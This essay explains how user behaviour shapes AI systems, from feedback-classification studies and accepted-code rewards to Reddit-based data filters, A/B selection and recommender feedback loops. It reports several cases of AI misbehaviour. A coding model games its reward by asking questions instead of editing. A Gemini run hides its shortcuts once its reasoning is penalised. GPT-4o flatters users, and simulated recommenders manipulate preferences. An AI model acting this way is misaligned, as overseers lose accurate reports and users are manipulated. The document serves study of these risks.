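In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent one user's comment from changing the model for everyone. A language model splits each message into separate points and compares each with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every fully correct answer to that request must satisfy it, and a "Spec" if only some correct answers would. Anything else, such as an unrelated request, is a "Null".

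"Can you make it shorter?" is a Fix if the user had asked for a summary of under 100 words and got 300. If the user hadn't set a limit, it is a Spec. If they want a separate text message as well as the summary, it is a Null.

The system learns from Fixes by self-distillation, which changes how it answers by default. Specs train a second component that reads each new request and the default answer, then decides whether to keep that answer or suggest a change. Nulls don't change anything. For one of the models tested, only 19% of the points in people's replies in real conversations were Fixes, while 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls.

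In a benchmark with simulated feedback, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 before training, 49.6 after ordinary self-distillation and 55.9 after selective training. Ministral3-14B fell from 49.8 to 48.7 with ordinary self-distillation but rose to 53.2 with selective training. With real conversations, Ministral3-14B gained about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, with almost no change on MMLU-Pro.

Simulated users are much easier to learn from than real ones. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to do. The feedback met these criteria in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% with real ones. Results from simulated users, including those for personalised models, may therefore make learning from conversations look easier than it is.

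The selective method helps only if the second component learns when to leave an answer alone. When the researchers removed the training examples in which the right decision was to keep the answer, the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, below the model's score of roughly 66 before any training. The component was probably refining answers that already followed their instructions.

### Learning every night

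DRIFT kept its gains over five rounds of training, but every round used the same set of old complaints. A model that keeps learning while in use also has to learn from reactions to its newest mistakes. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model shopped for 30 customers a day in an artificial online store, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Every morning it was tested on 50 unseen shopping tasks, and at first it scored about 13 out of 100.

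The results depended on who judged the attempts:

| Judge | Exam score on day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 64 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself, seeing the customer's words | 15 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that reads the customer's reaction | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three | |
| The same, but first checking for a clear verdict | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9 to 22 in the four runs after 60 days |

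The three collapses in the third row began when the separate model scored polite replies as approval. One customer had asked for loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the shopping model bought nothing. The customer said this was "perfectly fine", thanked it for trying, and left. The separate model scored the reply as full approval, with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a training example. A few mistakes like this were enough to cause a collapse because the shopping model had little else to learn from on the first night. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate model reading the replies, the shopping model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores of 3 or less.

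Kongsilp then built a version that ignores reactions unless they clearly indicate whether the result was good or bad. It classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. The test wasn't independent, because the new version's labelling guide included a reply almost identical to the loafers one. The new version also accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when true outcomes were used. Few of the attempts it accepted were failures, but the scores still fell after two weeks, for reasons that Kongsilp hasn't established.

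Interpreting a customer's words perfectly doesn't help if the customer doesn't know whether the task succeeded. In a second experiment, a somewhat larger model changed bookings and orders for simulated customers who couldn't see the database. The customers sincerely thanked the model for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the accepted attempts had failed. The share of exam tasks the model completed fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training only on true successes also lowered the share, to 13%, perhaps because most of the successes came from one kind of task and the model got worse at the others.

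In these simulations, learning from users worked only when the users could see the outcome and the judge kept failures out of the training data. Even then, the gains didn't last. The shopping task was also very simple. In the successful runs, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out, and the products it bought matched the requests no better than before.

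### Accepted code as a reward

Programmers can judge a suggestion better than those customers can, because they can read the code and run it. Pressing Tab in Cursor also has a clearer meaning than "thanks", since it puts the suggestion into the program. Accepted code is one of the best documented cases of a company training a model on its users' behaviour, though the evidence comes from the company itself.

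GitHub's Copilot seems to have used a simpler approach in 2022. According to Jackson and colleagues, an outside programmer found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers guess that the score predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion. They trained the suggestion model itself instead.

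A programmer may accept suggested code without reading it carefully and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports how much suggested code people accept and keep. A new Copilot model raised the amount kept by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub reports both as measures of success and may not have used either as a training reward.

Cursor also looks at what happens after an edit when it evaluates Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In an A/B test, Jackson and colleagues found that training on user responses made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but the signal is so noisy that each round of training needs billions of tokens from their sessions.

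Composer also learned to raise its reward without writing better code. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It began asking users clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions were useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. The share of edits that users keep would not have revealed the problem, because a model that attempts only safe edits scores well on that measure.

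## When a training signal counts as unplanned

Cursor's engineers wanted users' responses to train Composer, but they didn't want it to learn to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The users' influence on the model was therefore planned in one sense and unplanned in another. Someone who calls a training signal unplanned could mean any of four things:

- The user did not mean to teach anything. People usually open a search result because they want to read it.
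- A company collected the data for one purpose and later used it for another. A supermarket might keep receipts for its accounts and train a recommender on them years later.
- The designers chose the signal but not what the model learned from it, as with Composer's questions.
- The behaviour reached the model by a path that nobody treated as feedback.

Several of these can be true at once. The last is the hardest to satisfy because it requires that nobody building the system treated the behaviour as evidence of anything.

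### CAPTCHAs, clicks and viewing time

Here is how the most familiar signals fit these descriptions:

| | User did not mean to teach | Company reused the data | Model learned something designers did not choose | Nobody treated it as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words typed into reCAPTCHA | True of most people | Not for transcribing books | Mostly false | False |
| Clicks on search results | True of most people | Perhaps at first | True if engineers ignore position bias | False |
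| Viewing time | True of most people | Perhaps at first | True where it favours longer videos | False |

In all three cases, engineers set out to learn from what people did. The designers of reCAPTCHA wanted readings of difficult words, and YouTube deliberately adopted viewing time as a signal. Search and video companies would probably have kept some of these records anyway, for instance to bill advertisers, so they may have reused some existing data in the early days. But for the most part, the training signals were unplanned only on the users' side.

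The side effects are a partial exception. Search engineers don't want position bias, but researchers had measured it by 2007, so an engineer who trains on uncorrected clicks today has reason to expect it.

### Reddit votes and the text that models learn from

Reddit users post links and vote them up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. OpenAI used these votes to help choose the training text for GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the researchers wanted a large and varied collection of text. Archives of the whole web were big enough but contained a lot of gibberish, and paying people to sort through them would have cost too much. The researchers instead collected the pages behind every Reddit link with at least 3 karma.

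The GPT-2 researchers treated a link's Reddit score as a rough sign that other users had found it "interesting, educational, or just funny". Reddit counts the poster's own vote, so two more votes could be enough to reach the cut-off of three. Scores above the cut-off made no difference. This rule produced 45 million links. The version of the dataset used for GPT-2 left out links from after December 2017 and all Wikipedia pages. It had slightly over 8 million documents after the researchers removed duplicates and cleaned the text.

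The people who voted were trying to influence what other Reddit users saw, and some may have read only the headline. Radford and colleagues list examples of translation that occur naturally in the collection. One comes from a document quoting a person called Burr, who hates the word "perfume" and thinks the French "parfum" is somewhat better. Anyone who voted for that link out of interest in perfume also helped, very slightly, to train GPT-2 in French.

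Other researchers copied the rule. *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (2019) describes OpenWebText, a similar collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with more than 3 karma. That project also paired each page with the title of the Reddit post that linked to it, so titles written to attract readers became training data too.

Votes can even affect the selection of pages that nobody on Reddit has linked to. *DataComp-LM* (2024) starts with 200 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filters them in several steps. In one step, a simple text classifier scores each remaining page for quality, and the filter keeps the top 10%. The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, labelled as bad. The rest, labelled as good, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers,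 and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the ELI5 examples combined questions with their top-scoring answers.

The researchers also tried other sets of good examples. In each case they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the pages the filter kept, and scored it on 22 tests, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers:

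| Good examples for the filter | Model's score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2, a successor to OpenWebText, also consists of pages from upvoted links, yet it did worst, so upvotes alone can't explain the best result. In this comparison, the researchers tested ELI5 and OpenHermes only together, and both contain questions or instructions followed by answers. Perhaps that format helped more than the voting did. The researchers also tried a filter based on how likely other pages were to link to a page. Links are another by-product of what people do online, but in a test with smaller models this filter did slightly worse than no quality filter (26.1 against 27.5).

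*GneissWeb* (2025) still uses the classifier, alongside a second one, to prepare another large dataset, so the old ELI5 votes have some influence on that dataset too.

Reddit votes are clearly a case of reuse, since Reddit collected them to rank posts and AI developers later used them to choose training text. But the developers did treat the votes as feedback. They picked upvoted posts because they took votes as evidence of quality.

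The researchers chose those posts, but the classifier also learned a preference for Reddit's habits from them. It judges a page mainly by which words and short phrases appear in it. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's score the most. Some, such as "Why" and "Answer:", make sense for a filter meant to find explanations. But "Edit:" and "ELI5" are also high on the list. Reddit users write "Edit:" when they add something to a published post, which doesn't make an explanation any clearer.

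### Choosing versions by return visits

The influence of A/B tests can build up when a company repeats them. Suppose a company trains five versions of a chatbot entirely on textbooks and the judgements of paid annotators. It gives each version to a random group of users, keeps the one whose users come back most often, and builds the next five versions from that one. If the company keeps doing this, the chatbot will gradually acquire traits that bring people back, even though the company never uses data about visits to adjust the chatbot's parameters.

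We can estimate how quickly this happens. Take one trait, such as how often the chatbot ends its answers with a question, and suppose that it and the rate of return visits both vary between versions along the usual bell curve. Let *s* be the trait's standard deviation and *ρ* its correlation with measured return visits. On average, the winning version then exceeds the others' starting average by

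*ρ* × *s* × *m*,

where *m* is how far the highest of the versions typically lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For five versions, *m* is about 1.16. If the correlation is only 0.3, each round moves the trait by about 0.35 standard deviations, and five rounds move it by about 1.7. The chatbot would then show more of the trait than roughly 96% of the versions the engineers might have built at the start. (This assumes that every round has as much variety as the first, and that nobody notices the trait and corrects it.)

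Selection is much less precise than training, because engineers can pick only from versions they have already built, whereas training can adjust a model after every batch of responses. But selection doesn't require anyone to define a reward or even know which trait is changing.

OpenAI's way of updating ChatGPT meets the main conditions for creating an unplanned training signal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests promising models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

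*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose its April 2025 update. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on users. According to four employees, users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI released that version, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

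OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward when training the update, so this wasn't selection alone. Training may have produced the flattery and the A/B test may then have favoured it, but we can't tell from the published accounts how much each contributed. Meta's tests of its AI characters have the same problem.

OpenAI also deliberately measured versions of ChatGPT by whether people returned. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company may not have planned which traits this measure would favor.

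### Chat transcripts on the open web

Published chat transcripts are a better candidate for a training signal that nobody treats as feedback. Someone shares a chatbot conversation with a friend through a public link. A web archive copies the page, and a developer later trains a language model on the archive. The new model learns to predict the page's text, including the old chatbot's answers and the user's reactions to them.

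People are more likely to share a chat that was funny, alarming or impressive, so those chats will be overrepresented in the archive. Sharing a chat is a form of selection, like voting for a link on Reddit, but nobody counts the shares or reads them as approval. If someone posts a terrible answer so that others can laugh at it, that answer also enters the archive, and a model that learns to predict the page may become slightly more likely to write something similar.

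There is evidence for only parts of this path. In 2025 the Generative AI Newsletter reported that shared ChatGPT conversations had begun to appear in web searches, exposing private chats. This means search engines had found the pages, not that any developer had trained a model on them.

*DataComp-LM* left out everything Common Crawl collected from 2023 onwards, partly to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. The researchers evidently thought there was enough of it on the web to be a problem, though most of it could be articles and spam rather than shared chats. Common Crawl also respects robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell automated programs to stay away. A chat service can therefore keep its shared conversations out of the archive, but not copies that people paste into other sites.

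If transcripts get into an archive, a filter like the one in *DataComp-LM* may favour them. The words that raise a page's score include "Question:", "AI" and "assistant.", which are likely to appear in a published chat. This is an inference from the list of words, and checking it would require running the filter on real transcripts.

Some developers deliberately use chat logs as feedback, even though the people in those logs may not have meant to teach anything. Researchers who train on WildChat, for example, know what the collection contains.

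### An accident that did not involve users

A training signal can be unplanned without coming from people's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task.

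*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures on a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run did not contribute to any released model. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

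In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google had a record of what went into the reward and a similar run for comparison. Finding out how shared chats had affected a model would require finding the transcripts among billions of pages and training a second model without them.

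### Does everyday behaviour shape AI without anyone's design?

People sometimes make a broader claim, that everyday behaviour shapes AI without anyone's design. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. People constantly leave records of what they do, without meaning to teach anything.
2. These records affect which outputs earn a reward, which pages go into training data and which versions of a model companies release.
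3. What models learn from this depends partly on patterns in people's behaviour that designers did not choose and may not know about.
4. An effect that nobody chose came about without anyone's design.
5. Therefore, everyday behaviour shapes AI without anyone's design.

The first premise is true of most people, though some skip or click on posts to steer their feeds. The second has good evidence, including Cursor's use of keystrokes, OpenAI's use of Reddit votes and Meta's A/B tests. The third is true only of some effects. For example, if a developer trains OCR software on CAPTCHA answers, the software learns to read words as people do, which is what the developer wanted.

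One objection to calling these signals unplanned is that someone always chooses what to log and what to keep. Radford and colleagues decided that 3 karma was enough. The *DataComp-LM* researchers tried keeping the top 10%, 15% and 20% of pages and chose 10% because it worked best. OpenAI decided what its A/B tests would measure, then released the winner even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Saying that nobody designed any of this overlooks the people who made these decisions and gives them a convenient excuse.

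Defenders of the argument can reply that people who choose a signal don't necessarily choose its effects. The people who picked ELI5 posts for their clear explanations ended up with a filter that rewards the word "Edit:". OpenAI tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them. It believes that several changes approved for the April 2025 update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made the model more flattering, an effect nobody had chosen.

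This reply supports only part of the conclusion. The fourth premise is about effects, but the conclusion also seems to cover the decision to use people's behaviour at all. In nearly all the documented cases, somebody made that decision. A more defensible conclusion is that designers usually decide whether behaviour will shape a model but only partly decide how.

Even that excuse becomes weaker over time. The first team to train on viewing time might not have expected it to favour long videos, but later teams can test for this. After the April update, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. If it released another version despite similar warnings, the result might still be unwanted, but the company would have knowingly taken the risk.

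The objection is weakest against shared transcripts. Somebody chose to train on an archive of the web, but that choice covered billions of pages, and they may never have thought about shared chats. The 2023 cut-off in *DataComp-LM* shows that developers can consider model-written text and keep much of it out, though they also lose everything else people have published since. A developer who knows this and still includes the newer pages has accepted the transcripts along with the rest.

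## Systems that change the behaviour they learn from

People can click only on what a recommender shows them, so its past recommendations affect the data that engineers use to train its next version. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change people's behaviour and the system then learns from that behaviour. Retraining a system on records of its own use is routine, and it creates a loop even if engineers didn't plan one.

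A feedback loop may affect people in three ways, each of which needs separate evidence. It may change what people click on without changing their tastes. It may also change their tastes as a side effect of what they see. More worryingly, a system may learn to change people because this makes them easier to predict or satisfy.

### Two equally good videos

Suppose a website has two equally good videos, A and B, and each starts with one click. The site shows each visitor one of the videos, with a probability equal to that video's share of past clicks. Every visitor clicks on the video they see.

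The first visitor is equally likely to see either one. If it is A, then A has two of the three clicks, and the second visitor sees A with probability 2/3. After two visitors, there are three possible scores:

| Clicks on A and B | Videos shown | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | A, A | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| 2 and 2 | A, B or B, A | 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | B, B | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

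The scores remain equally likely however many people visit. With *n* visitors, each order in which *k* of them see A has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability that exactly *k* visitors see A is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is.

In the long run, A's share of the clicks is therefore equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. Even though people like both videos equally, there is a 20% chance that one of them ends up with over 90% of the clicks (10% for each video). The share also settles down, because after 10,000 clicks, one more barely changes it. An analyst who saw a large, steady lead could easily mistake it for a difference in quality.

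The loop does eventually favour a better video, but slowly. If 60% of the people who see A click on it and 50% of those who see B do, A will in the end get almost all the clicks. After 10,000 clicks, though, B is still ahead in roughly one run out of six.

The site can detect the problem if it records showings as well as clicks. Dividing clicks by showings gives 1 for both of the equally good videos. As with the correction for position bias, this doesn't help much if the site has hardly ever shown B.

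### More similar behaviour without more similar tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item based on how valuable it looked to them and its place in the recommended list. Users preferred the item in tenth place to the one in first only if it looked more than six times as valuable.

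The researchers compared four realistic recommenders. One ranked items by overall popularity, one by how well their attributes matched the user's past choices, and one by what the user's friends had chosen. The fourth used matrix factorisation, the method behind Hu and colleagues' television recommender. For comparison, they added a recommender that listed items in random order and an ideal one based on each item's true value to each user.

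The researchers measured how similar two users' behaviour was by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two people who each watched ten videos, four of them the same, would score 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so they looked at how far the overlap exceeded what the ideal recommender produced.

When each recommender was trained only once, the overlap between users rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With retraining after every round, it kept rising under all four realistic recommenders, without a matching gain in the items' value to users. The popularity ranking made randomly paired users the most alike. Users who got less value from their recommendations also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that the harm falls mainly on people whose tastes the system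 represents badly.

The simulation is small and artificial, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Because the simulated users' tastes were fixed, the experiment shows that behaviour can converge without any change in preferences. If a platform's logs show its users behaving more alike, that alone isn't evidence that the platform has changed what they like.

The loop also affects how engineers judge new recommenders. They often test how well a new one predicts logged choices, but people made those choices from lists that an older recommender produced. Chaney and colleagues point out that such a test favours systems similar to the old one. In a preliminary experiment, they found that giving different weights to the logged choices could both make recommendations more valuable and make users less alike.

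### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the data that results from using that model. A model *θ*\* is performatively stable if

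*θ*\* is the *θ* that minimises the average error on data from *D*(*θ*\*).

If engineers use a stable model, collect new data and retrain, they get the same model back. The performatively optimal model is the *θ* with the lowest average error on data from *D*(*θ*), the distribution of data that using *θ* would produce.

We can adapt the researchers' example of a biased coin to a video service. Suppose the service predicts whether a comedy fan will choose a comedy or a drama. With no influence from the service, comedy fans choose comedies 70% of the time. The more strongly the model predicts comedy, the more comedies the service shows, which raises the figure further:

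model's prediction = 0.5 + *θ*

actual chance = 0.5 + *μ* + *εθ*

Here *μ* is the fans' own leaning and *ε* is the strength of the model's influence. For drama fans, everything is reversed. If both *μ* and *ε* are 0.2 and the engineers start with *θ* at 0, repeated retraining goes like this:

| Round | *θ* | Predicted share of comedies | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
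| 2 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Limit | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

The stable value is *μ*/(1 − *ε*), which is 0.25. The predictions are exactly right there, but they don't measure taste alone, because the model's influence accounts for 5 of the 75 percentage points.

The optimal value is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or about 0.33. A model with this value predicts that fans will choose comedies 83% of the time, when they actually do so 77% of the time. It is biased, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188), because pushing people towards one choice makes their behaviour less varied. Retraining doesn't find this model, since each round treats the latest data as fixed. To find it, the training process would have to account for how the model affects people.

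Retraining doesn't always settle down either. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, the usual condition for it to reach a single stable point is that *ε* must be less than *γ*/*β*. In this general version, *ε* measures how far the data shift when the model changes, *γ* measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and *β* measures how much a change in the data or the model can alter the slope of the error. Roughly, people's responses to the model have to be weak enough that each round of retraining changes the model less than the last.

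The site with two videos narrowly fails this condition. If A has 90% of past clicks, it gets 90% of the next ones on average, so every share is a stable point and early luck determines which one the site settles at.

A stable model can still perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and one where retraining leads to the model with the highest error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under fairly strong assumptions, including that a small change to the model has a limited effect on the data.

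### Can a system learn to change its users?

In the comedy example, the model's influence is a side effect of ordinary retraining. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a system would learn to change its users because doing so improves its score. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, or by attracting users whose clicks are easier to predict and shaping users to be more predictable.

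The researchers say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is hidden if training still gives the system no tendency to learn that behaviour. For example, a recommender might benefit next month from changing someone's interests today, but training that rewards only the next click would normally hide this incentive. The researchers worry that engineers could accidentally reveal it when they change the training method.

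They tested this with two very simple tasks. In one, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if one of its guesses is above 0.5, the other number becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The program can therefore accept a slightly larger error now to get a smaller one later.

In the other task, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

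| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by 0.5 but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like a recommender giving up some engagement now to make its users more profitable later. The designers want a program that maximises only its immediate reward, so a program passes the test if it defects.

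Programs trained in the ordinary way on immediate reward almost always passed, but they often failed when population-based training was added with large populations. This method trains many copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. Each copy still trained only on immediate reward, but copies that had cooperated in earlier rounds had better scores when the method selected which copies to keep.

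Choosing between chatbot versions by how often users return could work the same way. It can reward changes in users that appear too late to be rewarded during the training of any single version.

A short training horizon doesn't fully solve the problem. One program that used a different learning method failed in three of five runs, even without selection between copies. It mostly repeated its previous move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation (reward 0) and defection usually followed defection (reward −0.5). This made cooperating look about as good as defecting, although defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round.

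Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic and that readers who like what they see use the service more. Readers' interests therefore changed under any recommender, and the experiment tested whether population-based training increased the change. It did, but only for recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Perhaps only the more accurate recommenders were good enough at the task to exploit their influence on readers.

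A possible remedy is to regularly rotate the copies among groups of users, so that the copy that changes a group doesn't benefit from the result. This greatly reduced failures in the two simple tasks but didn't work well in the news simulation.

### Making people easier to satisfy

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared recommenders with different training horizons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each simulated person's preferences as a direction on a circle. Everyone's preferences started near 130 degrees, but people whose preferences moved to around 270 degrees would choose items much more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The simulated people also shifted their preferences towards the items they expected to see.

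The researchers trained a myopic recommender to maximise engagement with the next item, and a long-horizon one to maximise engagement over a whole series of interactions. They also trained a long-horizon recommender with a penalty for changing people's preferences. The table shows how the items people chose scored against three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed from random recommendations.

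| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items people chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. An engagement measure would not reveal this, because it always uses people's current preferences. The myopic recommender shifted people's preferences in the same direction, but by less, so a change in preferences doesn't by itself show that a system was planning ahead.

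The penalty prevented most of the change, but the penalised recommender got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, so a company that adopted it would lose a lot of the engagement it now measures. The standard of comparison, preferences formed by random recommendations, is also debatable. Those preferences aren't obviously more authentic than others, and people's tastes can change for good reasons, such as learning about a subject.

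Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a world where manipulation increases reward, and they warn that not all real settings are like this. A real system can learn to change people's preferences only if its recommendations influence those preferences and some of the new preferences produce more reward. The training or selection process also has to last long enough to credit earlier recommendations for that reward, and the system needs enough data and capacity to find the connection.

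Some real recommenders plausibly meet the horizon condition. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning for recommendation and describe training for long-term engagement as a growing trend. But they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

### Experiments that turned ranking off

Field experiments can show whether ranking changes real people. The three-month test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election reduced the time people spent there. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) examined its political effects in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. People with the chronological feed saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

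*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a parallel experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. They found no effect on eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that a third experiment, which removed reshared posts from people's feeds, also found no significant effect on polarisation.

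These large, careful experiments count against the view that ranked feeds keep people politically hostile. They are weaker evidence about how people formed their attitudes. Three months without ranking may not undo the effects of years with it, and ranking still influenced what the participants' friends saw and shared. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* adds that stable attitudes generally don't respond to short-term changes in a product.

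Facebook's ranking also changed during the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to reduce the spread of misinformation. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. The ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison therefore probably showed less untrustworthy content than usual. This mainly affects Guess and colleagues' finding that the chronological feed showed people more of this content, but it also means that the experiment didn't test Facebook's normal ranking.

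Researchers have studied YouTube with automated viewers, programs that play videos and record what the site recommends next. Because the researchers control what the programs watch, they can see how recommendations respond to a particular viewing history. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine as finding little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see more and more of what they already agree with. Automated viewers can test whether YouTube leads viewers towards extreme videos, but they can't show how those videos would affect a person, because they have no opinions to change.

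### Experiments that changed or introduced ranking

Two experiments on X did find effects on attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

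An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives detailed results for the 1,256 people who completed the study. After a week with 91% less of this content, people felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. After a week with 23% more, they felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the US. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer and from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder. The experiment doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

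Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking with 4,965 American users over about seven weeks in 2023. They randomly assigned people to the ranked or the chronological feed and took account of which one each person had used before. They could therefore measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as the effect of switching it off:

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
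|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an overall index of opinions about policy and current events, a statistically significant effect. It had no significant effect on which party they supported or on their hostility towards the other side. Switching the ranking off had no significant effects.

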